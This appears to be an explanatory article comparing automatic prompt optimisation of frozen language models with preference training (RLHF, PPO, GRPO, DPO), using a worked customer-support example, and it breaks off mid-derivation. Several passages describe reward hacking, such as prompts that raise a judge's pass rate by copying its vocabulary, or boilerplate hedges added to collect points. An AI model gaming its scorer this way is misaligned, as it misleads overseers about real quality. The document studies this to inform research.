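# Optimising the prompt of a frozen language model compared with preference training

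## What is changed and what supplies the score

Prompt optimisation and preference training both change how a large language model behaves. Prompt optimisation leaves the model unchanged and automatically searches for better text to put in front of it. Preference training changes the model itself to make the kinds of answer people prefer more likely. Both methods need a score to judge whether a change is an improvement. The score can come from a written list of criteria or from a second model trained on people's choices, and either method can use either source. Published comparisons often change the method and the source of the score together, so it is hard to tell which produced the result.

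### Weights, prompts and demonstrations

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes training as adjusting the network's weights, the learned numbers inside it, to reduce its prediction errors on a large collection of text. A model is frozen if nobody changes its weights any further. The prompt is the text the model receives before it answers.

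A frozen model can still behave in many ways, because each prediction depends on the text before it. An instruction to answer in one sentence changes the output, and so do demonstrations, which are worked examples of inputs and good outputs placed before the real question in the prompt. Türkoğlu recounts tests of GPT-3, an early large model, on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. With the same weights, it got 64.3% of questions right without demonstrations and 71.2% with them. Even with demonstrations, GPT-3 did little better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. The researchers also left open whether the examples taught the model unfamiliar tasks or helped it recognise tasks from its training. If recognition explains most of the gain, a prompt can bring out abilities that a model already has but cannot add many new ones.

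### A support assistant and its score

Suppose a company runs a customer support assistant on a language model and wants to grade its replies. It writes a rubric, a fixed list of criteria with points for each. Answering the customer's question earns 0.4, inventing no company policy 0.3, stating uncertainty where there is some 0.2, and brevity 0.1. A judge, which is a language model doing the grading, reads a reply and decides yes or no on each item. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn such verdicts into one number with a weighted sum:

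$$\text{rubric score} = \frac{\sum_j p_j c_j}{\sum_j p_j}$$

Here $p_j$ is the points for criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if it does not.

A customer asks whether she can return opened headphones. The assistant's reply is brief, answers the question and flags uncertainty, but it also invents a 30-day grace period. It fails only the second item, so it scores 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. Another reply answers correctly and invents nothing, but it rambles and doesn't flag uncertainty, so it scores 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The company would surely mind the invented policy more, but an optimiser given only the total score can't distinguish between the two replies.

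Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, identify this as a general weakness of adding up points, because different patterns of failure can receive the same score. One remedy is a veto, as in *V-Rubrics* (2026), where a confirmed violation of a "pitfall" criterion cancels the credit a reply has earned elsewhere. Otherwise, the score is the fraction of the points on the remaining criteria that the reply earns. If the company treated invented policy as a pitfall, the first reply would score zero and the rambling one would score 0.4 out of a possible 0.7, or about 0.57.

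Rubrics also differ in how closely they fit the question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reprints one for a museum curator's request for five obscure artefacts to exhibit. Its ten items include a hard rule that the response name exactly five artefacts and a looser principle about engaging language. Gunjal and colleagues found that training on one generic list for every question did worse than training on a separate list of 7 to 20 items for each question, because the generic list left out what particular questions required. They got their strongest results overall by giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, although that rating doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria against each other.

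The judge can also introduce error. In *AutoRule*, Wang and Xiong (2025) had a judge apply each of their rules to the same replies 100 times, with some randomness in its output. On average, the more common verdict made up about 83% of the total, compared with the 50% expected from random verdicts. If the company's judge varied that much over the invented grace period, and was usually right, the same reply would score 0.7 on roughly five readings in six and 1.0 on the rest. *Autorubric* (2026) describes rubric scores as "interpretable but not deterministically verifiable", in contrast to scores from a program that checks an answer.

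The company could do without a rubric. It could show people two replies to the same question, record which one they prefer, and train a reward model on those choices. A reward model takes in a new reply and produces one number, higher for replies that people would probably choose. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that developers often build it from a copy of the language model, with an extra layer on top that outputs the number. With this method, nobody has to spell out what makes a reply good. Lambert traces the use of human feedback to problems that are hard to specify. But it also means that nobody sets a penalty for inventing a policy. If the people choosing between replies cannot tell a real grace period from a made-up one, the reward model has little chance of learning to penalise the invention. According to Gunjal and colleagues, reward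 models also tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting.

A scorer is the rubric with its judge, the reward model or the program that supplies the number. That number is a proxy score because it stands in for true quality. For the support assistant, true quality is something like whether the customer leaves with correct and usable information, which no one can observe directly for every reply. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls the true reward an idealisation, which researchers approximate with expert review or tests written independently of the scorer. These approximations can also be wrong.

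### Four combinations

Optimisation can change the prompt's text or the model's weights, and the scorer can follow fixed written criteria or be learned from preferences. Researchers have tried all four combinations.

*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) searches for prompts using written criteria. The method takes two prompts from a pool, collects the frozen model's outputs from each, and asks a judge which outputs better satisfy the criteria and why. A second model call rewrites the losing prompt using the judge's comments, the new prompt joins the pool, and the cycle repeats. The "preference" in the method's name is the judge's verdict on a pair. The method trains no reward model and changes no weights.

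*Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2024) replaces the written criteria with a user's choices. The user sees replies from two prompts and picks one. A small neural network learns from these picks to predict how good each candidate prompt is, and the method uses its predictions to choose the next pair. The language model stays frozen. In tests on 30 instruction-writing tasks, the researchers simulated the user by generating choices from each prompt's measured accuracy, so the results are better evidence about the efficiency of the search than about the quirks of real human preferences.

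Reinforcement learning on rubrics keeps the written criteria and changes the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, called rollouts, and an algorithm shifts the weights towards the attempts that scored well. Gunjal and colleagues drew 16 replies to each medical or science question, had a judge score them, and used the scores to update a model with about seven billion weights. *Autorubric* reports a smaller experiment of the same kind, in which the judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps. The average rubric score on the training questions rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined.

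The last combination is the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Rafailov and colleagues describe it, developers first train a language model to imitate good answers, then fit a reward model to human choices between pairs of its answers, and finally adjust the language model's weights so that its answers score higher on the reward model.

| Scorer | Text changes, weights stay frozen | Weights change |
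|---|---|---|
| Written criteria, applied by a judge | Rubric-guided prompt search (Singhal and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning on rubrics (Gunjal and colleagues) |
| Learned from preferences | Prompt search from preferences (Lin and colleagues) | Training with a reward model (the pipeline in Rafailov and colleagues) |

A comparison within one row or one column of this table changes only one choice. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, trained the same starting model with different scorers. Their best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's bare 1-to-10 rating on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. That result is evidence about the scorer, but not about whether changing weights is better than changing text. Comparing rubric-guided prompt search with reward-model training changes both choices, so if the prompt search does better, the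 cause could be the rubric, the prompt, or some interaction between them.

Some work does not fit into a single cell. Wang and Xiong had a model explain the preferences in a sample of 256 comparisons and distilled the explanations into written rules. During training, they added a judge's score on those rules to the score of an ordinary reward model, so the scorer was part written and part learned. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes placing a rubric in the prompts of Gemini and GPT models as a static handbook, which changes the text without any search or iterative refinement.

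### What "reward-model-free" leaves open

Researchers often sort methods by whether they use a reward model, and the label "reward-model-free" commonly causes confusion. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) divides preference methods into reward-based and reward-free ones, but its reward-free methods still train the language model's weights on human preferences.

The best known of these is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. DPO takes pairs of preferred and rejected replies and adjusts the weights to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. It needs no separate network to score replies, because the change in a reply's probability since training began serves as an implicit reward. Lambert writes that "DPO is learning a reward model at its core". In the table, DPO belongs with training on a reward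 model, since preferences supply the score and the weights change.

Whether a method uses reinforcement learning is separate from what supplies its score. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) sorts preference methods by whether they use reinforcement learning and whether they use a reward model, and it includes methods that use a reward model without reinforcement learning.

Rubric-guided prompt search leaves the model's weights unchanged and needs no reward model, because a judge scores outputs against written criteria. Reinforcement learning on rubrics can also work without a preference-trained reward model, but it changes every weight. The method of Lin and colleagues leaves the language model unchanged but trains a separate network to score prompts, much as a reward model scores replies. Describing a method as free of a reward model therefore doesn't establish what it changes or where its score comes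 from.

### How far the outputs have moved

Optimisation changes how likely a model is to give each possible reply, and KL divergence measures the size of that change. It is the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's new probability and its old one, averaged over the replies the model gives after optimisation. If no probabilities have changed, the divergence is zero.

Suppose that, when a customer asks about a refund, the support assistant answers directly half the time and passes the customer to a human the other half. After optimisation it answers directly 90% of the time. The KL divergence of the new behaviour from the old is

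$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37.$$

KL divergence is not a true distance, although researchers often call it one, because swapping the old and new behaviour changes the result from 0.37 to about 0.51. It also doesn't measure quality. The

 result would be 0.37 whether the direct answers were right or wrong, and the same if the assistant had moved to passing 90% of its customers on.

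Preference training commonly reduces the reward by a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model close to the kinds of output on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in the answers. A new prompt also changes a frozen model's output probabilities, so KL divergence can measure that change too. The length of a prompt edit is a poor guide to the size of the change. Wahi points out that a one-line instruction can change behaviour substantially, while a long addition may have very little effect.

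### The points of comparison

A method improves performance reliably if its gains hold across tasks and repeated runs when tested on cases the optimiser did not use. A single run scored on the cases that guided the search would be much weaker evidence. Singhal and colleagues ran their search on 50 examples from each of nine reasoning tasks, divided the remaining cases between choosing a prompt and testing it, and averaged the results over ten attempts.

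Reward hacking, which means raising the proxy score without improving true quality, can occur without any change to the weights. A support assistant that ends every reply with "please double-check this" may collect the 0.2 for stating uncertainty, whether or not the uncertainty is warranted. Wahi reports a case in which a change to a prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's job was to identify defects, and its precision at doing so did not change.

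Output drift is an unintended change in outputs, such as a new habit of apologising at length or a loss of variety. Consistency means giving equally acceptable answers on repeated tries, on rephrased questions and at later dates, though not necessarily in the same words. An assistant can be inconsistent without drifting, for example if it has always handled rephrased questions badly.

There are three competing positions on these points. The first is that optimising text is often better, because a model can learn more from language than from a score alone. *GEPA* (2025), which presents a prompt optimiser of the same name, takes this position. The second is that preference training is worth the extra resources, because it builds behaviour into the weights and can use judgements that people can make but not write down. The third is that the scorer matters more than whether it is used to change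 text or weights. Wahi takes a similar view, arguing that knowing whether methods change text or weights is not enough to rank them by their exposure to reward hacking.

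## The case for optimising the prompt

Whether optimising text is often the better choice, as the first position holds, depends on how the search for better text works.

### What the search maximises

Suppose the company with the support assistant has collected 100 past questions, each with a note of the policy that really applies. Write $D$ for this training set, $x$ for a question and $m$ for its note. Write $f(x;p)$ for the frozen model's reply to $x$ under prompt $p$, and $\mu$ for the rubric score. Prompt optimisation looks for

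$$p^* = \arg\max_{p}\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,m)\in D}\mu\big(f(x;p),\,m\big),$$

which is the text with the highest average rubric score over the training set. Only $p$ varies.

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) explains why nobody can solve prompt optimisation exactly. A prompt can be any string, so there are too many to try. Developers often can't access the model's gradients, which measure how a small change inside the network would affect the result. They also tend to have few examples and a small budget for running the model. If a system chains several prompts, developers can score only the final output, and that score doesn't show which prompt caused a failure. Practical methods therefore propose a limited number of candidates, test them and keep the best.

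The training average is also only a proxy for the company's goal of good replies to future customers. *GEPA* defines the goal as the highest expected score on new cases of the same kind, using at most a fixed number of rollouts. Most methods therefore choose the final prompt using validation cases that they did not use to write it.

Like PrefPO, some other methods search using comparisons instead of absolute scores. *UPA* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to compare replies from a new prompt with replies from the prompt it was derived from, on a scale from 1 to 5. Judges often favour the first reply, so the judge rates each pair in both orders and the method averages the two ratings. A statistical model then uses the wins and losses to estimate each prompt's quality.

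### Choosing demonstrations

One way to improve a prompt is to choose better demonstrations without changing the instructions. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues describe a simple procedure in which an optimiser runs the model on training questions and keeps the question-and-reply pairs that score above a threshold. These pairs are called bootstrapped examples because the model wrote the replies itself. The optimiser then draws random sets of them, puts each set in the prompt, scores the resulting prompts and returns the best one.

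If 20 examples pass the threshold and the prompt has room for four, there are 4,845 possible sets, or 116,280 possible prompts if order matters. Random search tries only a few of these. A sample configuration from DSPy, an open-source library for building and optimising language-model programs, tests ten randomised sets and a few simpler starting points, including one that keeps the examples in their original order.

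The threshold matters because demonstrations pass on any errors the scorer missed. With a threshold of 0.7, the reply that invented a 30-day grace period would qualify as a demonstration, and every call to the assistant would then include an example of inventing policy.

Another approach, which DSPy supports, is to find the training examples most similar to each question and build the demonstrations from those. For a question about opened headphones, the prompt would include examples about returning electronics, and for one about a late parcel, it would include examples about delivery. This makes better use of the space in the prompt, but the company no longer has a single fixed prompt to inspect.

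### Searching instructions and examples together

MIPROv2 optimises instructions and demonstrations jointly. According to DSPy, it first builds several sets of bootstrapped examples. A language model then drafts candidate instructions from summaries of the training data and the program's code, some of the bootstrapped examples, and a randomly chosen tip such as "be concise".

The last step is to search for the best combination of instructions and examples. With 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples, a single prompt has 324 combinations, and a system with two prompts has about 105,000. MIPROv2 uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to decide what to test next. By default, each trial scores one combination on 35 validation cases, and choices that have appeared in high-scoring combinations become more likely in later trials. At regular intervals,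 the algorithm takes the combination with the best average score so far and tests it on the full validation set. It returns the combination that scores highest on the full set.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested the original MIPRO and simpler methods on seven tasks with Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights. Whether instructions or examples helped more depended on the task. In predicting heart disease from patient data, the starting prompt got 26.8% right, optimised instructions 25.8% and optimised examples 79.2%. The starting instruction contained no diagnostic criteria, and the optimiser failed to find them. Instructions helped more on a question-answering task where the required format depended on whether the answer was a person, a date or a place. There the starting prompt scored 6%, examples 10.4%, instructions 14.6% and the two together 23.3%. A few examples can't easily cover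 a rule with many branches, and a company's returns policy probably has many branches too.

They also found that results differed greatly between sets of demonstrations, so a developer who picks a few reasonable-looking examples by hand may get results far from the best.

### From scores to written criticism

MIPROv2 uses scores only to choose among instructions, but an earlier method, OPRO, used them to generate new ones. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, gave a language model a list of previous prompts with their scores, sorted from worst to best, and some examples of the task. They asked it for new prompts that would score higher, tested these, added them to the list and repeated the process.

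On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM 2-L model scored 34.0% with no instruction and 71.8% with "Let's think step by step". It scored 80.2% with the best prompt OPRO found, which began "Take a deep breath". With another step-by-step instruction, which an earlier automatic method had generated using a language model, it scored only 58.8%, although a person would take that instruction to mean much the same as "Let's think step by step". Intuition is a poor guide to which wording works, which is a reason to test many wordings on the model that will use them.

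OPRO's optimiser model receives a score for each prompt but no account of what went wrong. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) adds this account by asking a language model to criticise an output, then to say how the prompt should change in response, and finally to rewrite the prompt. The paper compares this to backpropagation, the procedure that passes error signals backwards through a neural network during training, and calls the criticisms textual gradients. In one of its examples, accuracy on a reasoning task rose from 77.8% to 91.9%. The new prompt told the model to list every item with its quantity, add up the quantities and check the total.

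### How GEPA works

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, combines written criticism with a pool of competing prompts. It splits the training data into one set for generating feedback and one for validation, then scores a starting prompt on the whole validation set. Each round then proceeds as follows.

1. GEPA picks a parent prompt from the pool and runs the frozen model with it on a small batch of feedback cases, usually three.
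2. An optimiser model receives the parent prompt, the inputs, the outputs, the scores and any written feedback, and writes a new prompt.
3. The frozen model runs on the same batch with the new prompt. If the average score doesn't rise, GEPA discards the new prompt.
4. If the score does rise, GEPA tests the new prompt on every validation case and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the validation cases.

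The optimiser model's standard instructions are to find facts specific to the task and write them into the prompt, along with any general strategy that worked. This partly answers the worry that a prompt can only bring out what a model already has. A prompt may not add a new reasoning ability, but it can add a fact, such as the length of a company's returns period.

Optimised prompts can be much more detailed than the prompts they replace. For a system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia twice, the starting prompt named only the inputs and the desired output. GEPA's version included an instruction to use the second search to find what the first had missed. For example, if the first search had found the population of a small parish and the question was about the wider region, the second should be for the region.

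GEPA takes the prompts that are best on at least one validation case and removes any that another prompt matches or beats on every case and beats on at least one. The remaining prompts form the Pareto frontier. GEPA draws each parent from this frontier, and a prompt that is best on more cases is more likely to be chosen.

### One round on the support assistant

In this invented example, the pool contains two prompts. Prompt A, the starting prompt, is "Answer the customer's question politely." Prompt B adds "Reply directly, in two sentences at most." B scores higher than A on all four validation questions, so B is the parent for this round.

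The batch contains a question about water damage, one about returning an opened game and one about shipping to Norway. Using B, the assistant invents a policy in the first two replies and handles the third perfectly, so its scores are 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, which average 0.8. The judge's feedback on the second reply is that it promises a grace period that does not exist. The optimiser model writes prompt C, which adds to B: "State a policy only if it appears in the policy notes. Otherwise say so and offer to check." With C, the assistant scores 1.0 on the first two questions. On the third it offers to check when it should have answered, and scores 0.6. The average still rises to about 0.87, so GEPA accepts C and runs it on the validation questions.

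| Validation question | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I return opened headphones? | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| When will my parcel arrive? | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Why did you charge my card twice? | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| How do I change my address? | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.775 | 0.875 | 0.675 |

C has the lowest average of the three because it makes the assistant too cautious about ordinary questions. It can still be a parent because it is the best prompt for the headphones question. A has a higher average than C but is not the best on any question, so it can no longer be a parent. B is the best on three questions and C on one, so the next parent will be B with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4.

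If the search always rewrote the prompt with the highest average, it would rewrite B again and ignore C, the only prompt that stops the assistant from inventing a returns policy. Keeping C on the frontier lets a later round repair it. A rewrite that kept the ban on invented policies but told the assistant to answer ordinary questions directly might score 1.0, 1.0, 0.8 and 1.0, an average of 0.95. If the budget ran out before then, GEPA would still return B, which allows invented policies, because it chooses the final prompt by average score.

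*GEPA* tests this selection rule separately. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, rewriting prompts drawn from the frontier raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always rewriting the best prompt raised it by 6.1 points, and on an instruction-following test the result scored about six points below the starting prompt. The model, scorer and rewriting method were the same throughout, so the difference is evidence about how to search over text, not about whether changing text is better than changing weights.

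### Why written feedback might teach more

The support rubric has four yes-or-no items, so the judge can return 16 different patterns of verdicts, but these produce only 11 different totals. A total therefore carries at most about 3.5 bits of information, while the full pattern carries at most 4. A comment such as "the reply promised a grace period that does not exist" shows the optimiser model which words were wrong and what the policy is. An algorithm that receives only totals would have to compare many replies to identify grace periods as the problem, and it might never find the true policy.

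*GEPA* mainly argues that reducing a system's text output and the evaluator's messages to a score discards useful information. A program that fails to compile scores zero, for example, but the compiler's error message may identify the faulty line. People can also add information by noting why they marked an answer down. GEPA's software page calls this information "Actionable Side Information" and compares its role to that of a gradient.

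It is less certain how much the written feedback contributes. DSPy's *GEPA in depth* warns that a metric returning only a number produces a "much weaker version" of the optimiser. But in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) mostly ran GEPA without written feedback, and the prompts it produced still raised the reward. Their optimiser models received each question, reply and reward, and a capable model can often work out from these why one reply scored higher than another.

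Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested the comparison with gradients more directly. They ran gradient-style prompt optimisers on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic, and put wrong answers in the feedback. If feedback worked like a gradient, the wrong answers should have made the prompts worse, but accuracy did not fall significantly. On two of the three tasks, asking a model to improve the prompt without any data also helped, though feedback usually helped more. They suspect that most of the gain comes from general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping within a length limit, and that the prompts rarely include anything learned from a particular question.

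These experiments could detect only large effects, and they didn't include GEPA. The finding also may not extend to tasks that depend on particular facts. General advice can still be sound when the feedback contains wrong answers, but if the feedback gave the support assistant the wrong returns period, that error could end up in the prompt. Still, the results weaken the claim that written feedback helps because it precisely diagnoses each error.

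Any comparison with reinforcement learning also has to account for the fact that GEPA receives written comments, while the training algorithm receives only a number. An advantage for GEPA could therefore come from the difference in feedback rather than from changing the prompt instead of the weights.

### The practical advantages

Prompt optimisers usually need relatively few rollouts. GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100 rollouts per task with Qwen3 8B, mostly for validation. The reinforcement learning runs it was compared with used 24,000 each, and *GEPA* reports outperforming them by 6 percentage points on average. Biddulph and Carroll found that reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model doing the task before it stopped improving. Needing fewer rollouts matters most when each one is slow or expensive, for instance when an agent has to run a long simulation.

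Prompt optimisation also works on models whose weights the developer can't access, including many of the most capable ones. GEPA's main runs on GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial OpenAI model, cost $86 in total. According to DSPy, a typical simple optimisation costs about $2 and takes about ten minutes.

Developers can also reuse an optimised prompt on a different model. *GEPA* optimised prompts entirely with Qwen3 8B and then tested them on GPT-4.1 Mini, whose average score rose by 9 points. Prompts optimised for GPT-4.1 Mini raised it by about 12. An update to Qwen's weights could not be transferred to a different network like this. When a provider replaces a model, the developer can try the old prompt on the new one and rerun the search if the results are poor.

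The last advantage is that people can read what the search produced. DSPy saves an optimised program as a plain text file, and GEPA can keep a record of every candidate, its parent and its score on each validation case. If the support assistant starts offering a grace period, the company can look for a sentence in the prompt that encourages it, delete that sentence and rerun the tests. Restoring the previous file undoes the change exactly. Biddulph and Carroll see readability as an important safety benefit, since a reader may be able to spot and remove an instruction to exploit the scorer.

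But a readable prompt can have effects that no reader would predict. *GEPA* shows this by running the optimiser in reverse, to find harmless-looking additions that lower a model's score. One prompt mixed facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into the normal instructions for problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model began ending its answers with the literal placeholder from the formatting instruction. Someone reviewing that prompt would probably have found it odd but harmless, so prompts need to be tested as well as read.

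### Length, running costs and the optimiser model

A prompt has limited space, and a model may stop following instructions reliably well before the space runs out. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that models become less dependable when they have too many constraints to satisfy. Defenders of prompt optimisation reply that good prompts need not be very long. *GEPA*'s prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which contain several full demonstrations. Developers can also penalise length or set a limit. In *optimizing gepa for production*, the company Decagon reports that in its own tests a limit of 1,500 characters made prompts four times shorter and reduced performance by 0.8%. That is encouraging for a narrow task, but it is weaker evidence for an assistant that has to follow hundreds of unrelated policies.

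A long prompt also adds to the cost of every call, whereas behaviour trained into the weights takes up no space in the prompt. If the support assistant has a 1,500-token prompt and handles 100,000 questions, the model processes 150 million extra tokens. Those tokens cost $15 at the $0.10 per million that Hugging Face's *Open-Source AI Cookbook* lists for a small model, and $150 at ten times that price.

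The usual reply is that a better prompt can make a cheaper model good enough. DSPy's *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA* gives an example in which GPT-5.4 nano writes haiku, and an automatic metric checks syllables, tense, the number of adjectives and articles, and several other features. Optimisation raised the small model's score from 78.1% to 90.1%, above the 82.4% that the full GPT-5.4 scored with the original prompt. The larger model did not get an optimised prompt, though, so the comparison favours the small one. The new prompt also includes instructions to use few adjectives and minimal articles, which the metric rewards. Adding the metric's checks to the original prompt might have achieved much of the gain, but the example doesn't test that. If the running cost remains too high, a developer can use the optimised program to generate training data and fine-tune a smaller model on it, but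 the weights are then no longer frozen.

The method also depends on a capable optimiser model. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) repeated OPRO with Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion weights. According to *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025), OPRO's success depended heavily on the model, and smaller ones struggled to use a long history of earlier attempts. Decagon also reports that small optimiser models failed with GEPA. GEPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends a leading model but says that models as small as Qwen3 4B have worked. In the GEPA paper, Qwen3 8B gained an average of 9.6 points across six tasks while rewriting its own prompts, which also suggests that the optimiser need not be a leading model.

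A developer can use a strong model to rewrite the prompt and a cheap one to do the task. The Hugging Face example needed about 16 calls to the optimiser model and more than 2,000 to the task model. The optimiser calls can still cost more in total, because each one uses a more expensive model and a longer input. According to DSPy, when GPT-4o rewrites prompts for the much cheaper GPT-4o mini, the rewriting often costs more than all the test runs. But the developer pays for rewriting only when running the search, and customers' questions go only to the cheaper model.

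## The case for preference training

Preference training changes the tendencies that a prompt optimiser must work around in a frozen model, and its supporters think this is worth the extra cost. Their argument starts with how the training changes a model's probabilities.

### From choices to a reward model

In the standard pipeline, preference training follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate answers that people wrote. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, give the usual reason for adding comparisons between answers: expert answers are expensive and can't cover the full range of what people want. Comparisons are also easier for raters, who, as Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, can often tell which of two answers is safer or more helpful without being able to write the ideal one.

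The reward model for the company's support assistant can learn only from the pairs of replies that raters see. If every rejected reply is rude, the reward model will learn about politeness but nothing about invented grace periods. If the two replies are nearly identical, the raters' choices will be noisy.

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects these choices to rewards. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of reply $y$ to question $x$. The probability that a rater prefers reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ is

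$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. Each pair contributes a penalty of $-\ln\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the reward of the preferred reply and $r_l$ that of the rejected one. The penalty is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred reply 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 lower.

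Only differences between rewards count, so adding 5 to the reward of every reply to a question would change nothing. A single reward therefore has no absolute meaning, unlike a rubric score of 0.7. For example, in *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an account of how an open model was trained, an Amazon team scored replies from several public datasets with one reward model. The preferred replies in one dataset averaged −4.23, while the rejected replies in another averaged 12.08. The team warns against ranking the datasets by these numbers, since the scores have no common zero.

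The formula also assumes that one number can summarise what people like about a reply. If some customers want a one-line answer and others want the full terms, the reward model learns a compromise between them. Zhao points out that the formula treats this disagreement as random noise, although it may reflect real differences in what people value.

### The trade-off between reward and distance

The next step is to train the language model to earn more reward without moving too far from where it started. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ for the starting model's probability of giving reply $y$, and $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability after training. The aim is to maximise

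$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big),$$

averaged over questions. The first term is the average reward of the model's replies. The second is the KL divergence from the starting model, multiplied by a positive number $\beta$ that sets the price of moving.

This problem has an exact solution. At the best trade-off, shifting a little probability from one reply to another can't help, so $r-\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ must be the same for every reply. Solving for $\pi$ gives

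$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Each reply's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the support assistant replies to the question about opened headphones in one of three ways. It usually sends the customer to the help page, sometimes gives a correct but curt answer, and occasionally gives a correct answer and explains how to start the return.

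| Reply | Reward | Starting probability | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the customer to the help page | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| Correct but curt | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.052 |
| Correct, with steps for the return | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.946 |
| Average reward | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.94 |
| KL divergence from the start | | 0 | 0.30 | 2.02 |

At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the original probabilities by these gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing each by their sum, 2.15, gives the probabilities in the table. The best reply is more than three times as likely as before, but the curt one is still slightly more likely because it started with three times the probability of the best one. At β = 0.25 the multiplier for the best reply is about 2,981, and that reply gets almost all of the probability.

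A low β therefore helps when the rewards are right, but it also makes errors in them more dangerous. If the raters had liked the invented grace period and the reward model had given it a 2, the assistant would have invented a policy 95% of the time, by the same arithmetic.

### How PPO and GRPO approach the optimum

The formula is impossible to apply directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible reply. Training algorithms instead approach the solution by sampling replies and making many small updates.

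Miao and colleagues describe proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as the most widely used algorithm for this stage. The model writes replies to a batch of questions, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty from the scores. A second network, the critic, predicts the reward to expect from each point in a reply. The advantage is the difference between the actual result and this prediction. PPO makes the tokens in a reply more likely if the result was better than predicted and less likely if it was worse.

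The reward estimates are noisy, so PPO also limits how much one batch can change the model. With a limit of 20%, once a token's probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.12, raising it further does not improve the training objective, however good the reply was. This limit keeps each update close to the model that generated the batch, while the KL penalty keeps the model close to the starting model over the whole run.

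Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a critic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the dominant choice for training reasoning models. The model writes several replies to the same question. To get each reply's advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's average from the reply's reward and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four replies earn 0, 1, 1 and 2, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. According to *WildTrace* (2026), GRPO keeps PPO's clipped updates and a KL penalty while avoiding the overhead of a critic.

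If all four replies earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that wrote every query in the wrong format, so every attempt failed and the reward stayed flat. A short round of supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred correct examples got some attempts to pass, and reinforcement learning then began to work with the same reward.

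Neither algorithm depends on where the reward comes from. Chang and colleagues used GRPO with a learned reward model, but GRPO can also use a judge's rubric score or the result of a program's test.

### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same target without sampling any replies. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by running the exact solution backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

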